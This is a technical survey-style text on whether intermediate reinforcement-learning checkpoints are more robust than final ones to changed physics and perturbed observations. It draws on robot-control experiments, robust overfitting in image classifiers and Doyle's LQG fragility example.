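Gábrisch and Megyeri studied three simulated robots, the Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the Humanoid, which has arms and legs. Each robot earns reward for moving forward quickly, plus a fixed bonus for every step it stays upright. Training episodes normally stop after 1,000 steps, so the agent loses no reward for a gait that would end in a fall at step 1,100. To find out how far the robots would get without this limit, the researchers saved 20 checkpoints from each of 10 training runs and measured speed, the number of steps before a fall, and distance, defined as speed multiplied by steps.

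The experiments used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy, for all three robots. For Hopper, they also used smoothed PPO, which is designed to withstand perturbed observations, and SPPO-SGLD, an adversarially regularised variant of smoothed PPO that looks for harmful perturbations during training. The table compares each run's last checkpoint with the checkpoint that went farthest. All values are medians over the 10 runs.

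| Robot and algorithm | Last: speed | Last: distance | Farthest: speed | Farthest: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 2.81 | 2,861 | 2.38 | 3,207 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 5.16 | 6,856 | 5.09 | 7,823 |
| Humanoid, TRPO | 3.94 | 14,212 | 3.72 | 14,212 |
| Hopper, smoothed PPO | 2.62 | 2,567 | 2.83 | 5,630 |
| Hopper, SPPO-SGLD | 1.85 | 3,021 | 2.21 | 4,396 |

The last checkpoint is one of the 20 candidates, so the candidate that runs farthest must run at least as far as the last one, and only the size of the gain is informative. With TRPO, the gain was 12% for Hopper and 14% for Walker2d, and there was no gain for Humanoid. With smoothed PPO, the distance more than doubled.

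The gain for smoothed PPO is probably an underestimate. The TRPO robots could run until they fell, but the researchers stopped the smoothed PPO tests at 2,000 steps because they were short of computing power. Dividing distance by speed gives a rough estimate of 1,990 steps for the farthest-running smoothed PPO checkpoints, so most of them were evidently still hopping when the test ended. The last checkpoints fell after about 980 steps.

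Gábrisch and Megyeri attribute the pattern to "overfitting to speed", meaning that training keeps making the robot faster and, as a result, less stable. The TRPO results for Hopper fit this explanation, since the last checkpoint was typically also the fastest, and the one that went farthest was 15% slower. The fastest smoothed PPO checkpoints fit it too, since they covered only 1,879, a third of the best distance. But a trade of stability for speed can't explain the last smoothed PPO and SPPO-SGLD checkpoints, which were slower than the farthest-running checkpoints of the same method and also fell sooner.

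Changing the length of training episodes made far more difference to the TRPO robots than choosing among checkpoints did. In one scheme, the researchers doubled the limit to 2,000 steps halfway through training and halved the number of episodes in each batch, so that the total amount of data stayed about the same. In another, they started with a limit of 125 steps and 160 episodes per batch. Whenever two thirds of the episodes in a batch reached the limit, they doubled the limit and halved the number of episodes, up to 4,000 steps and 5 episodes. These are the distances for the last checkpoints:

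| Robot (TRPO) | Limit fixed at 1,000 | Limit raised to 2,000 | Limit growing from 125 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,861 | 5,944 | 13,370 |
| Walker2d | 6,856 | 17,622 | 25,484 |
| Humanoid | 14,212 | 31,951 | 37,905 |

The growing limit multiplied Hopper's distance by 4.7 and left its speed almost unchanged, at 2.80. Humanoid ran 2.7 times as far and also got faster, while Walker2d lost some speed. At least two of the three robots could therefore become more stable with little or no loss of speed. Dividing distance by speed again shows that the Hopper policies fell after roughly 1,020, 2,110 and 4,770 steps, each soon after the length of the longest episode it had met in training. Training does not penalize a gait that drifts slowly towards a fall if the episode ends before the fall affects the reward. Much of the weakness of the converged Hopper policies therefore came from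 what training rewarded, and stopping earlier could do little to correct it.

Checkpoint choice still mattered with the growing limit. It took Humanoid from 37,905 to 51,577, a gain of 36%.

Longer training episodes did not help smoothed PPO. With a limit of 20,000 steps per episode, the last checkpoints reached 2,093 instead of 2,567, and the farthest-running ones reached 5,471 instead of 5,630. The step limit in the tests could hide an improvement in the farthest-running checkpoints, but not in the last ones, because those fell over after about 700 steps. For SPPO-SGLD, the last checkpoints improved slightly and the best ones got slightly worse.

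### New bodies and new physics

Ada and colleagues asked whether a policy that has learned one task will work in a slightly different one without further training. They saved policies at regular intervals and tested them on robots with different proportions or weights, or in surroundings with different friction or gravity. These tests changed the dynamics, but the policies still received accurate observations of the robots.

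Their results depend heavily on one setting of PPO. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes several updates from that batch. For each action in the batch, let ρ be the probability that the updated policy gives it, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when the batch was collected. Let A be the action's estimated advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. PPO maximises

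$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)\big]$$

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. If an action has a positive advantage, making it more likely raises L only until ρ reaches 1 + c. Beyond that point the action contributes no gradient, so it drops out of the update. Most work on robot control uses c = 0.2, which lets an action become about 20% more likely before it drops out. Ada and colleagues reduced c to between 0.01 and 0.05 and named this strict clipping. They argue that it discards samples that would otherwise fit the policy too closely to the training task. It also makes each batch change the policy less, so 1,000 iterations with strict clipping may represent much less change than 1,000 iterations without it.

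Humanoid policies were trained with the normal body and then tested in a shorter body, a taller body and one that carried a box in its right hand. The box weighed 5 units and the rest of the body 40, so the load pulled the robot to one side. With c = 0.01, the return in the box-carrying test rose until about training iteration 1,200 and then fell. The policy from iteration 1,200 also worked in the short and tall bodies. With c = 0.1, every saved policy failed in all three bodies, so early stopping alone would not have produced a policy that worked in any of them.

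High friction gave the opposite result. The researchers raised the ground's friction to 3.5 times its training value, which made the robot's feet sink in. With c = 0.01, the best policy was the last one, from iteration 1,500, with an average return of 8,283. With c = 0.1, the best policy came from iteration 300 and scored only 1,078. Stopping at iteration 1,200 to do better with the box would have meant losing some return on the high-friction ground.

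The gravity tests also show that the direction of a change can matter as much as its size. A Humanoid trained with c = 0.025 could run at half normal gravity with the last saved policy. At one and a half times normal gravity, an equally large change, it needed an earlier policy, and the researchers used the one from iteration 600.

The Hopper tests varied the torso's weight from 1 to 9 units, compared with 3.5 during training. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which was used to train some of the agents, an adversary applied physical forces to the robot but did not alter its observations. Policies from the last 150 iterations of RARL handled torsos of 3 and 4 units but became unstable at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. A single earlier policy, from iteration 175 of a variant that averages the value estimates of the agent and the adversary, handled every weight from 1 to 7, with average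 returns between 2,792 and 3,279. With strict clipping and no adversary, policies from around iteration 395 did well with a torso of 6 units, but later ones did worse.

The best iterations generally came earlier as the torso got heavier. Above 5 units, the best adversarially trained policies clustered between iterations 150 and 300. But the trend was slight for the agent that handled the widest range of torso masses, which also received a bonus for keeping its actions random. Its chosen iteration was 508 for torsos of 1 to 4 units, 479 for 5 to 7, and 463 for 8 and 9. That 45-iteration difference is small given how much the agent's returns fluctuated between iterations.

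Ada and colleagues report the spread across 32 randomly seeded copies of the test environment, not across training runs, so the peak at iteration 1,200 comes from one policy's training history. The pattern across torso weights is better evidence because it recurs with several training methods.

### Would the same checkpoints cope better with perturbed observations?

A late policy might do badly with a box because its gait leaves little room for error, because it relies on the robot's exact weight, or because it corrects its mistakes too weakly. These causes would affect its tolerance of noise in different ways, which a simple model can illustrate.

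Let x be how far a robot leans away from its normal posture. At each step, the policy corrects a share k of the lean that it observes. The observation contains an error δ, and an unexpected steady push w, such as the pull of a box, adds to the lean:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+\delta_t)+w$$

With accurate observations, the lean settles at w/k. With no push and independent random observation errors of standard deviation σ, the lean varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ√(k/(2 − k)). If k rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the lean caused by the push falls from 5w to 1.25w, but the standard deviation caused by noise rises from 0.33σ to 0.82σ. The later policy therefore handles the box better and the noisy sensor worse. If k fell during training, both effects would reverse.

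Reliance on exact physics works differently. A policy may have learned precisely how hard to push off for a torso of 3.5 units. With a torso of 7 units, that push-off is wrong at every step, which adds to w but has no effect on δ. The robot's failure with a heavy torso doesn't suggest that it would fail with a normal torso and a noisy sensor.

The robot's room for error affects how well it withstands both kinds of disturbance. Suppose the robot falls whenever its lean exceeds some limit. If training produces a faster gait with a lower limit, both the box and the noise will make the robot fall sooner, so this part of the failure should carry over from one kind of disturbance to the other.

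Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, provide some evidence that such gaits exist. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with PPO, SAC and TD3, and measured each policy's return after each of 1,000 alternative single updates. Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how often an update sharply reduced their return. For some policies, as many as a tenth of the updates cut the return by half or more. After such an update, the robot usually moved just as before until it made a sudden misstep. In one comparison of two Hopper policies, the fragile one had a curved gait and was sometimes faster than the stable one, which hopped upright.

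Small changes to the policy's parameters and small errors in its observations both affect the robot only by slightly changing its actions. In that respect, these tests are closer to observation noise than a heavier torso is. However, an update changes the policy consistently for the whole episode, while sensor noise varies from step to step. The tests also compare policies with the same return, so they don't establish that fragile gaits become more common during training.

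Distance before a fall is an even less certain guide. A bad result with perfect sensors probably does predict a bad result with poor ones, since a policy that falls after 980 steps is unlikely to last longer when its sensors are worse. But a good result may not predict another good one, because an undisturbed robot can repeat a precise cycle of movements for thousands of steps even if a small sensor error would knock it over.

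The friction result is another reason for caution. Among policies with the same clipping, the iteration that performed best differed between two changes to Humanoid's physical conditions, so there is no particular reason to expect either iteration to perform best under noisy observations.

Some practitioners prefer slightly earlier policies when the observations will change. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning entry in a robot clothes-folding contest, describes moving from a simulator to a real robot. The author started from a strong policy that was not the latest, because the latest ones had overfitted most to quirks in how the simulator drew its images. Moving to a real robot changes the physics as well as the images, however. The author also chose the policy by judgement, without a controlled comparison, and then trained it further on the real task.

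In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to stand on one leg and tested every checkpoint with noisy observations. The noise included slowly varying errors in the observed orientation, as well as random errors and a short delay in the observed joint speeds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot neither hopped nor put its other foot down. The best checkpoint came at step 262,000 of 400,000 and was not the one with the highest training reward. Training reward had almost no correlation with success.

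On 90 held-out movements, this checkpoint succeeded in 98.9% of trials with accurate observations and 61.8% with noisy ones. The agent had trained with random observation noise and random pushes, but without an adversary. The tests also used a different physics simulator from training, so noise was not the only change. An intermediate policy did best here under perturbed observations, but success rates swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints, so the best one could be a temporary high with no general decline after it.

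### Late decline and oscillation

An intermediate checkpoint can beat the last one in two situations. In a late decline, policies get steadily worse after some point, so most late checkpoints are worse than most from the middle of training. In oscillation, individual checkpoints vary around a level average. Training for less time avoids a late decline but doesn't help with oscillation, because the last checkpoint of a shorter run is just as likely to be a bad one.

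Oscillation alone can make intermediate policies look better than the final one. Suppose that the returns of 20 checkpoints vary independently around a constant average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best checkpoint's return will then exceed the last one's by about 1.87s on average, and the last checkpoint will be the best in only one run out of 20 on average. A researcher who compared the best with the last over many runs would therefore find a large and consistent advantage for intermediate policies, even though training had done no harm.

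The fluctuations in robot control are large enough for this to matter. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO on four simulated robots and measured how much the clean return after one further update varied with the data used for that update. The standard deviation was 106 for Ant, 234 for Hopper, 265 for HalfCheetah and 799 for Walker2d. If 20 checkpoints of Walker2d varied that much, the best would beat the average by around 1,500 points on the calculation above. The real figure would probably be lower, because returns in these tasks tend to have a long lower tail. An unlucky update can make the robot fall, which lowers the return by more than any lucky update raises it.

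How much a policy oscillates also depends on the algorithm. Jabs and colleagues changed PPO to favour actions whose predicted returns had fewer extreme values. With similar returns, this reduced the standard deviation from 234 to 58 for Hopper and from 799 to 196 for Walker2d. For HalfCheetah, the change increased it to 413.

Clean return can also decline late in training. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PPO's performance dropped gradually over long training on several simulated robots, though not on others. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that performance collapsed in three of four robot tasks and three of six Atari games. Its agents trained for longer than is usual in benchmarks, and their updates did not shrink over time as they do in many standard set-ups. A policy that has begun to collapse will usually have a low perturbed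 return too, even if it has not become more sensitive to noise.

The medians from Gábrisch and Megyeri don't show whether there was a late decline or oscillation, since either would make the best of 20 checkpoints better than the last. To tell them apart, one could average several neighbouring checkpoints in each run and compare the middle of training with the end. One could also check when the best checkpoints occurred. They would cluster before the end in a late decline, but would be spread over the whole period after convergence in oscillation around a constant average.

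The Hopper tests by Ada and colleagues provide better evidence of a systematic change. The best iterations came earlier as the torso got heavier, which gradual specialisation to the original body would explain but oscillation would not. However, these tests show specialisation to the robot's physics. The single Hopper run that peaked 80% of the way through adversarial training is not enough to show a similar decline under perturbed observations.

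Many implementations still return the final policy by default, as *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, although nothing guarantees that it was the best one. Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying it. One alternative is keeping a copy of the best policy so far while training continues. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) did this by holding each policy fixed for several episodes and comparing its lowest return with that of the stored copy. It used the lowest return instead of the average to penalize policies that usually ran well but sometimes fell. However, the assessment episodes had no added observation noise, so a fast gait with little room for error could still be selected if it happened not to fall.

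## Can overfitting explain a loss of robustness late in training?

A policy overfits when further training improves its results under the training conditions but worsens them under others. If the agent trains in a limited set of situations, such as ten levels of a game, it may memorise what to do in each. If its simulator supplies exact observations and fixed physics, the policy may come to depend on both. If it trains against one adversary, it may learn to counter only that adversary. Any of these could lower perturbed return late in training, but they need different remedies. For example, adding game levels does little for a policy trained only on exact observations.

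### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

The clearest case of robustness falling late in training comes from image classification. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on adversarially perturbed images and tracked the error on perturbed test images. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the error fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when they first cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four image collections they tried.

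In another CIFAR-10 test, they limited the overall size of the change to an image (its ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Stopping early lowered the error from 31.1% to 28.4%. These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its error on the test images, but this choice can hardly account for a gap of eight points.

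In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) removed the effect by adding training images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows accuracy on test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for networks trained for 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at last epoch |
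|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |

With 20 million generated images, longer training also helped. In a set of runs with larger batches, final accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400, and the longest run's best checkpoint came at epoch 2,358.

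The late decline in robustness seems to depend a good deal on how often the network is trained on the same image. Every epoch used 50,000 images, however many were available, so a network without generated images was trained on each image 400 times. With 500,000 generated images, the network was trained on each of those about 28 times and on each original image 120 times, and the late decline disappeared.

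In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation besides a shortage of data. They found that robustness stayed level if they never cut the learning rate, and began to fall whenever they did. They argue that smaller updates let a network form intricate boundaries around individual training images. For example, if an adversary adds a faint cat-like texture to a training picture of a dog, a network that memorises the picture learns to associate the texture with dogs. An adversary can then make the network mistake a cat for a dog by adding more of that texture, which cats already have.

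The two explanations are compatible. Wang, Pang and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, but with enough images their networks didn't overfit. Small updates may allow a network to memorise its training images, which helps it fit the training data when the set of images is limited.

More recently, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at which images the networks memorise. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy began to rise on perturbed versions of the 10,000 hardest images and to drop on perturbed test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. Removing hard images from the training set made the network more robust.

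An image that is hard for one network can be manageable for another. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs. At their most robust checkpoints, all 60 networks of the smallest design misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images, compared with 1,559 for the largest design. They argue that a small network can't represent the features that would identify these images reliably, so it can fit them only by memorising noise. They proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network.

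Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, describe a different change. Their final checkpoint relied less than their most robust one on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help tell a car from a bird, but they also count as evidence for a truck, which adds to the training loss. Late in training, the network lowers its loss by relying less on such shared features.

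### What carries over to reinforcement learning

These classifiers were all trained on perturbed images, so their closest counterparts in reinforcement learning are agents trained against an adversary that alters their observations. We can learn little about ordinary training from robust overfitting, because a classifier trained only on clean images has almost no accuracy to lose under a strong attack. Much the same is true of ordinary robot policies.

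Even an adversarially trained agent should be less prone to memorising than a classifier, because it keeps gathering fresh data. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018), for example, PPO collected 2,048 steps of experience, trained on them ten times and then collected new ones. Zhang and colleagues' tests of checkpoints from adversarially trained robots fit this prediction, since return under attack mostly kept rising, although Hopper's dropped at the end.

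An agent can also avoid situations that it can't handle, whereas a classifier has to label every image. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. If an adversary can fully corrupt the agent's observations on the bridge, even unlimited training won't make the crossing safe. But if another route gives only slightly less reward, the agent can learn to take it. Without such a route, the agent is in the same position as the small network with its unlearnable images.

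However, fresh data are not necessarily varied. They come from the states that the agent's own policy visits, and the range of these states may narrow as the agent settles on one way of doing the task. They may also leave out the situations that perturbations would cause. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that agents lost a great deal of return under attack when they had gathered their experience without perturbations, even if the training objective included a regularisation term. The paper suggests that this happens because such experience covers too few bad situations.

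### Memorised levels and starting positions

Agents restricted to fixed levels do memorise them. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes and tracked their return on separate test mazes. All the plotted agents reached the maximum return on their training mazes. As training continued, test return fell for a few agents with small training sets but stayed flat for many others, especially those with more training mazes.

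The researchers also made the objects in each training maze good or bad at random, so that nothing learned in one maze could help in another. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum return, which they could do only by memorising.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found that memorising persists with surprisingly large training sets. They trained each agent for 256 million steps on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. Overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The agents that met a new level in every episode did best on unseen levels, much as the classifiers did best with millions of generated images. But the paper compares the training sets using agents at the end of training, so the comparison doesn't show when the overfitting developed.

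Cobbe and colleagues also covered parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles during training, which improved results on unseen levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues started agents in random places and made them repeat their previous action at random. This randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting when used in training, or reveal it when used in tests. Neither study reports return under perturbed observations, and a policy that has memorised its levels may still cope with disturbances in them.

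Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's experiments connect memorising with observation noise more directly. In Thrower, one of their tasks, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on a random seed. They trained PPO agents without an adversary on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. They then added Gaussian noise to the observations. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

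| Training seeds | No noise | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.2 | Drop at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −106.0 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | −74.4 | −84.8 | −100.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −69.0 | −106.3 | 54.0 |
| 10 | −52.7 | −72.6 | −103.0 | 50.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −64.2 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

The agents trained on one seed lost the least when noise was added, whereas they should have lost the most if memorising a few seeds made policies sensitive to noise. This was partly because they had learned so little that would work on new seeds. Comparing the agents trained on 5 and 100 seeds is fairer, because they scored about the same without noise. Those trained on 100 seeds lost 10 points less at the higher noise level, but only 2 points less at the lower one.

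In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, robustness did not consistently rise or fall with the number of training seeds. At a noise variance of 0.001, agents kept 53% of their return with 1 training seed, 70% with 10 and 55% with 100. So training in varied situations clearly improves clean return in new situations, but seems to offer little protection from noise.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also saw a late decline, in a harder version of Thrower with five boxes. With one training seed, the agent first learned a simple policy that worked slightly better on unseen seeds, then became so specialised that its return on them fell. Because the observations were accurate throughout, this kind of decline would show up in clean return if the tests used new situations.

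### Dependence on exact observations

Fresh episodes can't correct a dependence on exact observations, because a noise-free simulator supplies exact observations in every episode. But sensitivity to noise grows during training only if something causes it to, and one possible cause is that the policy gradually learns to use faint signals.

Suppose that a robot has two almost identical sensor readings, x + d and x − d. The shared part x varies with a standard deviation of 1, and d varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The best action is x + 10d. A linear policy with weights a and b computes

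$$a(x+d)+b(x-d)=(a+b)\,x+(a-b)\,d$$

If training uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference from the best action, the policy learns each term at a rate proportional to the variance of its signal, so it learns to use x 10,000 times faster than d. Both weights start at zero, first settle near 0.5, and much later reach 5.5 and −4.5.

Independent noise of standard deviation σ in each reading adds noise of standard deviation σ√(a² + b²) to the action, which is 0.71σ early in training and 7.1σ at the end. Training has made the policy ten times as sensitive to noise while removing an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the typical size of the action. More clean data would make this outcome more certain. Training with observation noise would prevent it. If σ is 0.1 during training, a − b settles at about 0.2 instead of 10.

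Real policies are nonlinear, and many optimisers learn faint signals faster than plain gradient descent does. The example gives a reason to expect robustness to noise to fall late in training, but it isn't evidence that this happens. The robots that specialised in their original bodies late in training are some evidence that policies come to depend on a simulator's physics, but not that they come to depend on its exact observations.

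### Overfitting to one adversary

An agent trained against one adversary can do well against it and badly against others of the same type. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated robots. The adversaries left the robot's observations accurate but changed its actions by up to 0.25, where the agent's own actions ranged from −1 to 1. Some agents trained alongside one adversary, and others alongside three, facing one chosen at random in each episode.

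The researchers then swapped the adversaries between training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary but very poorly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three generally still performed well after the swap. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the first group to a robot that has learned to walk in a wind that always blows from the north. The robot leans into that wind, so a wind from the south can topple it.

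The adversaries in groups of three might have been weaker, since each took part in only a third of the episodes. Tests with altered friction and mass make this less likely to be the whole explanation. On a held-out set of such changes, Hopper's average return was 472 after ordinary training, 913 after training with one adversary and 1,598 with three. But the advantage of three adversaries over one was much smaller for HalfCheetah (6,046 against 5,664) and Ant (3,272 against 3,206).

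The same thing could happen with perturbed observations. If an adversary always raises a sensor reading by ε, the policy can learn to subtract ε. It will then be off by ε when the sensor is accurate, and by 2ε when a different adversary lowers the reading by ε. Whether this gets worse late in training depends partly on how the adversary changes. The wind-farm controllers that trained only against the latest adversary generally got worse with accurate sensors. The adversarially trained robots became more robust to an attack that was not used in training, perhaps because their training also penalised large changes in action under any small perturbation.

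A policy can also overfit to the strength of its training adversary. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues adjusted the adversary's strength in each state according to how much damage an attack could do there. The resulting policies were robust to a wider range of perturbation sizes than policies trained at one fixed strength.

### Telling the causes apart

If an agent is trained without an adversary, overfitting would most plausibly reduce its robustness to noise late in training by making it depend on exact observations. Memorising training situations should mainly reduce clean return in new situations, and the noise tests with different numbers of seeds give little reason to expect more than that. An adversarially trained agent could also overfit to its adversary. If it trains on a small, fixed set of levels, it could also show the kind of robust overfitting seen in classifiers.

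A researcher could separate these causes by testing every checkpoint of a run in several ways and then repeating the run with one change to training.

| Overfitting to | Return should fall late in training with | Return should hold up with | Change to training that should prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited set of situations | New situations, even without noise | Training situations | More levels or starting positions |
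| Exact observations | Noisy observations, even in training situations | Accurate observations, even in new situations | Observation noise |
| One adversary | Newly trained adversaries | The adversary from training | Several adversaries |

The test with newly trained adversaries requires many adversaries. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attacks on the observations of simulated robots in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They found that the settings that produced the strongest adversary against one agent were often ineffective against another, and they trained 2,328 adversaries per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Refitting the attack to each checkpoint should therefore include retuning its settings.

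If return drops only when observations are noisy, the cause may still be a gait with less room for error rather than overfitting. One can check this by feeding each checkpoint the same recorded observations, with and without noise, and measuring how much the noise changes the policy's actions. If this effect grows during training, the policy has become more sensitive to its input. If it stays the same while the robot falls more often, the gait is the more likely cause.

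## Does optimising reward use up a policy's safety margin?

A policy can become fragile late in training without overfitting. Suppose that deployment matches training exactly, except that one sensor reads slightly high. If the reward never depended on how well the policy handles such an error, nothing in training favours a policy that tolerates it. Where a small gain in reward requires a large loss of tolerance, further optimisation will produce both.

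How often optimising reward reduces robustness depends on the reward function. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) measured robustness by the absolute drop in return under observation noise. They proved that, for any pattern of noise and any task in which the agent keeps revisiting every state under every policy, there is a reward function that makes all policies immune to the noise, and another that makes a policy immune only if the noise leaves its action probabilities unchanged. So optimising reward doesn't have to reduce robustness, but in some tasks it does, and the best-known example comes from control theory.

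### Doyle's example

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle described a small system whose optimal controller can fail after an arbitrarily small error. The system has two states, x₁ and x₂, but the sensor measures only x₁:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

A dot means rate of change, u is the action, and y is the sensor reading. The random disturbances w and v have intensities σ and 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller must minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets the weight on deviations relative to control effort. In reinforcement-learning terms, the reward is the negative of that expression.

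Control theorists call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, and they can compute its optimal controller exactly. The controller estimates both states from past readings and applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates. Whenever a reading differs from what the controller expected, it corrects both estimates by d times the difference. The two constants are

$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

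*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) defines the gain margin by the largest and smallest factors m that can multiply the strength of this feedback loop while the system remains stable, meaning that deviations die out instead of growing. In Doyle's system, a motor that is m times as strong as expected affects stability in the same way as a sensor whose readings are m times the true value. The margin therefore covers one kind of changed physics and one kind of perturbed observation.

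Stability requires every coefficient of the system's characteristic polynomial to be positive. Two of them depend on m:

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0,\qquad 1+(1-m)df>0$$

Rearranging gives

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}<m<1+\frac{1}{df}$$

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one unchanged. A sensor that reads 1% too high is therefore enough to remove stability. With q = σ = 2,300, an error of 0.04% is enough. Even as q and σ approach zero, the upper limit on the error never exceeds 6.25%.

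A constant sensor offset does not destabilise the system, but the controller greatly amplifies it. If the sensor always reads δ too high, setting the rates of change to zero gives x₁ = df·δ. With f = d = 10, an offset of 0.01 moves the true x₁ by 1, and an adversary with a perturbation budget ε can move it by at least 100ε. The cost function penalises this drift only slightly, through the extra control effort, because x₂ settles at −x₁ and x₁ + x₂ stays at zero.

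Training with noisy observations does not guarantee a good margin. The objective already includes random sensor noise, yet with q = 60 the controller tolerates an error of only 1%, and increasing that noise without limit would raise this only to 2.5%. Random errors partly cancel in the controller's estimates, whereas a systematic error does not.

Most of the fragility comes from having to infer x₂. If the controller could measure both states exactly and used the same f = 10, it would remain stable for every m above 0.2. This guarantee applies to errors that scale both readings by the same factor. If only the x₁ sensor is wrong, the system becomes unstable once that sensor reads 10% too low. Simulated robots usually receive both positions and velocities, so they are closer to the case where both states are measured than to Doyle's example. A policy that must infer velocities from camera images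 is closer to Doyle's.

### Policy search on the same problem

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether reinforcement learning finds the same kind of fragile controller. They used a version of Doyle's system that acts every 0.1 seconds, with q and σ set to 1,000. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the system. They ran gradient ascent for 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best result. To save time, they computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated episodes.

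The best policy's cost was 148,800, about 8% above the optimum of 137,300. It was stable for gain factors from 0.9633 to 1.0109, compared with 0.9802 to 1.0007 for the optimal controller. In exchange for the 8% higher cost, the policy tolerated an upward gain error about 15 times as large, though still only 1.1%.

Their other example was a simplified flexible aircraft, which combines a slow rigid motion with a faster, lightly damped vibration. They measured its disk margin, a number m_d such that the system tolerates any gain factor between 1/m_d and m_d, along with some errors in timing. The optimal controller had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 trials, policy search found controllers with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. The gain error that these near-optimal policies could withstand thus ranged from just over 1% to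 31%. In a task like this, choosing carefully among policies with similar returns could add a lot of robustness. Jarne Ornia and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It looks for the most robust policy whose return is within a set tolerance of the best achievable.

Venkataraman and Seiler also tried to recover the lost margin during training by multiplying the action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b between 0 and 0.4. The reward then depended on how well the policy performed with errors inside the loop. Stronger random disturbances shrink the margin in Doyle's example, because they make d larger and the controller then reacts more strongly to each reading. The researchers repeated the training with random factors 20 times for each b in Doyle's example and 25 times in the aircraft example. In both, a larger b gave a larger average disk margin and a lower average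 reward.

### Does training pass through more robust policies first?

Doyle's example shows that the optimal policy can be fragile, but not that policies become less robust as they approach it. An intermediate checkpoint will be more robust than the optimal policy only if training passes through more robust policies first, which can depend on the initial policy.

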